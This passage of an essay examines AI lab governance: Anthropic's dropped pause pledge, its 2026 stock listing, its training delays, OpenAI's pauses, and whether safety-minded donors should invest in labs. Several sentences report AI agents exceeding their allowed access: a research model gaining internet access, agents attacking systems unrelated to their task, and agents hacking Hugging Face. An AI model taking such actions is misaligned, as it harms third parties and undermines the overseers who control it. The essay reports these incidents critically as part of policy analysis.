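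Other critics think the character of a lab's leaders hardly matters. Frontier models cost so much, they argue, that only large technology companies and investors can pay for them, and these backers will prefer a lab that looks certain to release what it builds. A lab that puts safety ahead of profit will run short of computing power and fall behind, leaving only profit-maximisers at the frontier. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and the board reinstated him within days.

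This argument explains a lot, but it does not always hold. Customers often want reliable models, so safety can be profitable, and a profitable lab depends less on its next funding round. The argument does predict that a lab will drop a safety promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

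Anthropic offered other commitments in exchange. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for outside review. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, but accepts that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

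The reasoning for the change is respectable, since a careful lab that stops for a year may lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence to a careless one. But the change is hard to reconcile with the race to the top, in which one company's restraint is supposed to lead others to raise their standards. In February, Anthropic said that its most important commitment, to pause, would instead depend on what its competitors did. Two and a half years after its first policy, rivals had copied the format, but Anthropic did not consider their promises strong enough for it to keep its own. Anyone who had invested because of the pause commitment learned that it was conditional.

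### November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though Nolan reports that its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. One of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

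The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its safety reputation to attract investors and employees, has weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center also said in its announcement that Anthropic presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

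The signers have little else in common. They include Nate Soares, whose institute has warned about AI for decades, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics signed, as did the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. This breadth is impressive, but it makes the statement harder to interpret. The Center accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, while an accelerationist who complains about "self-serving regulation" is more likely to think Anthropic wants too much regulation. Some signers also run or fund companies that compete with Anthropic or prefer open models.

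Geoff Ralston's signature is more telling because he runs a fund for safety startups, so he can't object to for-profit safety work as such. He evidently sees a difference between selling safety tools and racing to build the most powerful models.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried "to create a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. This statement repeats the theory without new evidence for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Their view may reflect Anthropic's lead as much as how careful it is, since the leading lab is the most likely to reach dangerous capabilities first.

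Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and other safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

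Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These claims can both be true, because Amodei was measuring what Anthropic might lose to its rivals, while the forecasters were measuring how much time everyone gains. Anthropic's researchers can keep making progress with the models they already have, so starting one training run six weeks late delays the technology by far less than six weeks.

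Another of Amodei's measures, which may matter more, is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's group estimates that if this continued throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His own figure for a legal waiting period is 60 to 90 days, and a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months.

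These numbers show that the delay achieves very little if no other company follows. That is consistent with the race to the top, because on that theory most of the benefit comes when others follow. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined the call for guardrails on the day of the announcement, but joining a call is much easier than delaying a model. The delay also weakens Kaplan's argument from February, because Anthropic has now slowed down alone, at least briefly, and evidently thought that doing so would help.

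### Does OpenAI's pause count?

OpenAI had already stopped work twice that year. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The second pause was shorter than Anthropic's delay but covered more of the company's work. Afterwards OpenAI cut off live internet access for frontier training and built a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

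The September pause began about a week after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, so pressure from Anthropic may have made it easier. But the model's escape onto the internet is enough to explain the pause, since even a company that didn't care about its rivals' reputations would have had good reason to stop. The pause is therefore poor evidence for a race to the top.

An accident at OpenAI may have done at least as much to make Anthropic more careful as Anthropic's example did to make OpenAI more careful. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He urged every lab to behave as if it had happened to them. Anthropic then delayed its own training, two months after OpenAI's pause.

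## Should people who fear advanced AI own shares in the companies building it?

People who thought AI might cause a catastrophe led Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. Tallinn led the Series A in May 2021, which raised $124 million when the median Series A raised $11 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million Series B a year later. The legal scholar Gad Weiss reports these figures in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). A venture capital firm, Spark Capital, then led a $450 million round in May 2023 that also included Google, Salesforce and Zoom.

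### Tallinn's Plan A

Tallinn was sceptical about the dangers of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups and joined the board of DeepMind. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). When he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, he got in touch immediately.

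Even then he had mixed feelings. He liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because a new competitor might speed up the others. He turned down a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research, but Anthropic and other labs he had funded hadn't signed it. Anthropic's Jack Clark said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

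Replacing careless investors could help in two ways. The new investor might influence the company, and the profits would go to somebody who planned to spend them well. Plan A was mainly about influence. In a later online exchange with critics, Tallinn defended a policy of roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", which depends mainly on the profits.

He gave three reasons for investing. First, well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have taken venture capital from the start, perhaps at a better valuation. Second, he gives away more when he is richer. Third, his donations are needed most if AI moves fast, which is also when AI shares should do well, so the investment works as a hedge.

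The first reason is convincing about Tallinn's money but less so about his reputation, which a venture capitalist couldn't have replaced as easily. Tallinn thinks the founders didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy, and that pointing to sympathetic backers may have helped them recruit.

Tallinn conceded that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon. He also doesn't know whether the net effect of his investment was good or bad. He said only that a world in which he had declined to invest didn't seem obviously better.

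### Why Wei Dai said no

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early proposal for digital money, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or become personally involved in something that seemed likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Dai also expected that owning shares would bias how an owner thought and spoke about Anthropic.

When somebody pointed out how much good 350 times the money could do, Dai expressed no regret, mostly because it is hard to find people who can be trusted to spend it. Dai gives the example of MIRI, which Dai thought should campaign for a pause back when it was trying to build safe AI itself. Now that MIRI does campaign for one, Dai worries that it is overconfident about one kind of risk and neglects others. Dai has often regretted directing resources to other people, and thinks investing to give would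 make sense only if the giving were clearly beneficial.

Dai's reply to Tallinn is stronger than the usual complaint about dirty money because it casts doubt on the benefits. But few donors to any cause could show that their gifts are clearly beneficial by Dai's standard, and the same reasoning would rule out much safety philanthropy funded from other sources.

Tallinn at first took Dai to be relying on functional decision theory, in which a person chooses as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. On that view, "somebody else would have invested" is a poor excuse, because the other investor may be making the same excuse. Dai replied that the argument relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Dai is too unsure how to apply theories like functional decision theory to people to rely on them, and suspects that human decisions are barely linked in the way they require.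 Tallinn apologised and said he had used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts.

The worry about shared excuses arises even without a special theory. Tallinn noted that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who also invested in the Series A, followed a similar policy. If each man would have replaced the other's money but nobody else would have, each could call his own stake replaceable even though the two together were not. Tallinn has to argue that venture capitalists would have replaced them both, which is plausible for a team that had just left OpenAI but can't be checked.

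Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who debated this with Tallinn, argued that Anthropic might have lost recruits and goodwill as well as cash if the wider safety community had refused to support the new lab. Ellen accepted that a refusal would also have alienated the founders and deprived the community of its influence and any profits, but still thought it the better course.

Ellen also argued that people reasonably take an investment as an endorsement, and that investors then find it socially harder to criticise the company. Tallinn agreed that investing can be taken as an endorsement, a concern that had given him pause in 2021, when he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. His own record is mixed evidence on whether investing discourages criticism, because in 2023 he openly expressed doubts about Anthropic while praising it as the most careful lab. Ellen's suggested remedy would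 take little effort: investors should publish their concerns before they invest, so that recruits know what to watch for and can hold the executives to account.

### An invented example

Suppose a worried donor put $10 million into a lab's early round and the stake grew 350-fold, as in the question to Dai. It is now worth $3.5 billion. Let *r* be the replaceable share of the money. Let *u* be the share of the proceeds that reaches useful safety work in time. Finally, let *h* be the harm from each dollar that nobody else would have supplied, measured as the safety spending needed to make up for it. Leaving aside what else the original $10 million could have bought:

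Net benefit = *u* × $3.5 billion − (1 − *r*) × $10 million × *h*

The investment breaks even when *h* = 350*u* ÷ (1 − *r*). If the money was 95% replaceable, only $500,000 of it added to the lab's budget, compared with $5 million if it was 50% replaceable.

| Share of proceeds that does good in time | Break-even harm per added dollar, 95% replaceable | Break-even harm per added dollar, 50% replaceable |
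|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7,000 | $700 |
| 10% | $700 | $70 |
| 1% | $70 | $7 |

The donor should have stayed out if the harm per added dollar was greater than the figure in the table. Someone who thinks the money only bought a few more chips might put the harm at $5, in which case the investment passes in every row. Someone who thinks it helped bring a catastrophe closer might put the harm at many thousands of dollars, or deny that any amount of safety spending could make up for it, in which case the investment fails even in the 95% row. Judging the investment therefore requires some view of the harm as well as an estimate of replaceability.

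The payoff from Tallinn's hedge is also tied to any harm the investment does. A stake grows 350-fold only if the company becomes enormous, and that is when its early funding is likely to have done the most to intensify the race.

Spending the proceeds in time matters as much as replaceability. Cutting the useful share of the proceeds from 100% to 10% lowers the break-even figure as much as cutting replaceability from 95% to 50%. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes some of Tallinn's money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn says that about half of his giving isn't listed there, and that illiquidity and cryptocurrency prices have limited how much he gives.

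Proceeds can also go elsewhere. Bankman-Fried had backed efforts to reduce the risks of AI, and FTX put $500 million into Anthropic. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic's stock market listing has made its shares easier to sell. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. A person who buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq pays another shareholder, and Anthropic benefits only slightly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. For a small investor today, the harm from added funding is close to zero, so Dai's concern about bias is the better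 reason not to buy.

### Charities that get richer when Anthropic does

Bias matters more when the shareholder also pays for the field's research and watchdogs. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion given away by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, which relies partly on estimates, puts his early investment in Anthropic at $20 million to $50 million. It also reports that he and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025.

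That is a real sacrifice, and it means Moskovitz can't profit personally from those shares. But the charity that holds them still gets richer when Anthropic does well, so the charity now has the conflict of interest he had.

Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, alleged on X that this holding had grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Bass argued that organisations funded from it can't judge Anthropic independently, and even said that METR, which evaluates frontier models, is on Anthropic's payroll. The payroll claim is wrong if taken literally. METR told the news outlet Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has been stricter. The concern about independence is harder to dismiss, because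 METR's stated rule doesn't obviously cover a foundation that owns a lot of Anthropic stock.

Personal ties add to the problem. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of the scaling policy. According to Ellen, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its Conflict of Interest Policy that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and promises to deal with these ties openly and fairly.

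Much more money is coming from Anthropic's own staff. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the same shares would be worth about $100 billion, ignoring dilution. The pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to causes such as malaria prevention.

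Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky has written that its employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Even if nobody directs the donations, groups whose work is useful to Anthropic may find donors more easily than groups that want it shut down. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may equally have thought the group ineffective, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Transformer has a stake in this too, since Coefficient is its main funder.

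Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, denies that Coefficient is Anthropic's charity. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient has funded useful work at Redwood Research, which it helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called on Redwood to help analyse the incident. Berger says that Redwood's work wouldn't exist without philanthropy. This is decent evidence that money from technology fortunes can pay for scrutiny of AI companies, though the company in this case was Anthropic's main rival.

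Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. New donors will help less with this one if their wealth is also in Anthropic shares. Some people in the field want such donors to sell much of their stake, partly because a donated dollar buys less when every other donor is rich at the same time. The same effect weakens Tallinn's hedge. Their suggested replacements include leveraged bets on other AI companies, which would spread the financial risk but still leave donors hoping for an AI boom.

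### Can the terms of an investment protect a mission?

An investor might accept all these problems if a contract could hold the company to its purpose. Weiss examines the main devices that Anthropic and OpenAI have tried and is sceptical of them all, mostly on theoretical grounds. In a summary for the corporate governance institute ECGI, he says two companies are too small a sample to support general conclusions.

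Non-voting shares are meant to let a company take money without giving up control. FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. In March 2025 The New York Times reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no votes and no board seats. But investors who supply money or computing power that a company can't do without have influence, with or without votes. Non-voting shares also don't help a safety-minded investor who hoped to steer the company.

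Board seats have the same weakness. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal control when it fired Altman, but it backed down after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2026). Weiss argues that even perfectly public-spirited directors may yield if the alternative is the company's collapse. Outside directors also know less about the product than its makers, so they may miss a danger that a founder with a conflict of interest would have spotted.

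Anthropic lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust is therefore weakest when nearly all the shareholders want the same thing, such as an end to an expensive safety measure.

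Profit caps are supposed to make owners less greedy. OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. Under such a cap, the donor in the invented example would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $2.5 billion. Weiss argues that caps do little to restrain technology companies that invest to get early access to new models, or investors who profit through side deals. Caps can even backfire, because an owner who has little to gain from long-term growth has less reason to accept lower profits now for the sake of safety.

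OpenAI's caps didn't last either. Its $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 reportedly depended on removing them within two years. When it finished restructuring in October 2025, it announced that all shareholders now held ordinary stock.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects its directors from shareholder lawsuits for putting safety before profit. Weiss thinks directors hardly need this protection. Directors of an ordinary company can defend safety spending as good for its long-term value, courts rarely second-guess them, and Silicon Valley investors avoid suing founders because it hurts their reputation. The status is also weak evidence of how a company will behave, since Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation too. Weiss suggests that structures like these may work better as public relations than as enforcement.

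He also objects that they scare off capital and talent, which slows AI development. Many people in this debate would see the slowdown as an advantage.

Weiss thinks ordinary contracts can do more than special legal forms. A company's charter or a shareholder agreement can let an investor veto specific decisions. In Anthropic's case, these might have included weakening its promise to pause. But it is hard to get founders to agree to such terms. If Tallinn is right that Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere, he did little harm by investing, but he was in no position to demand a veto.
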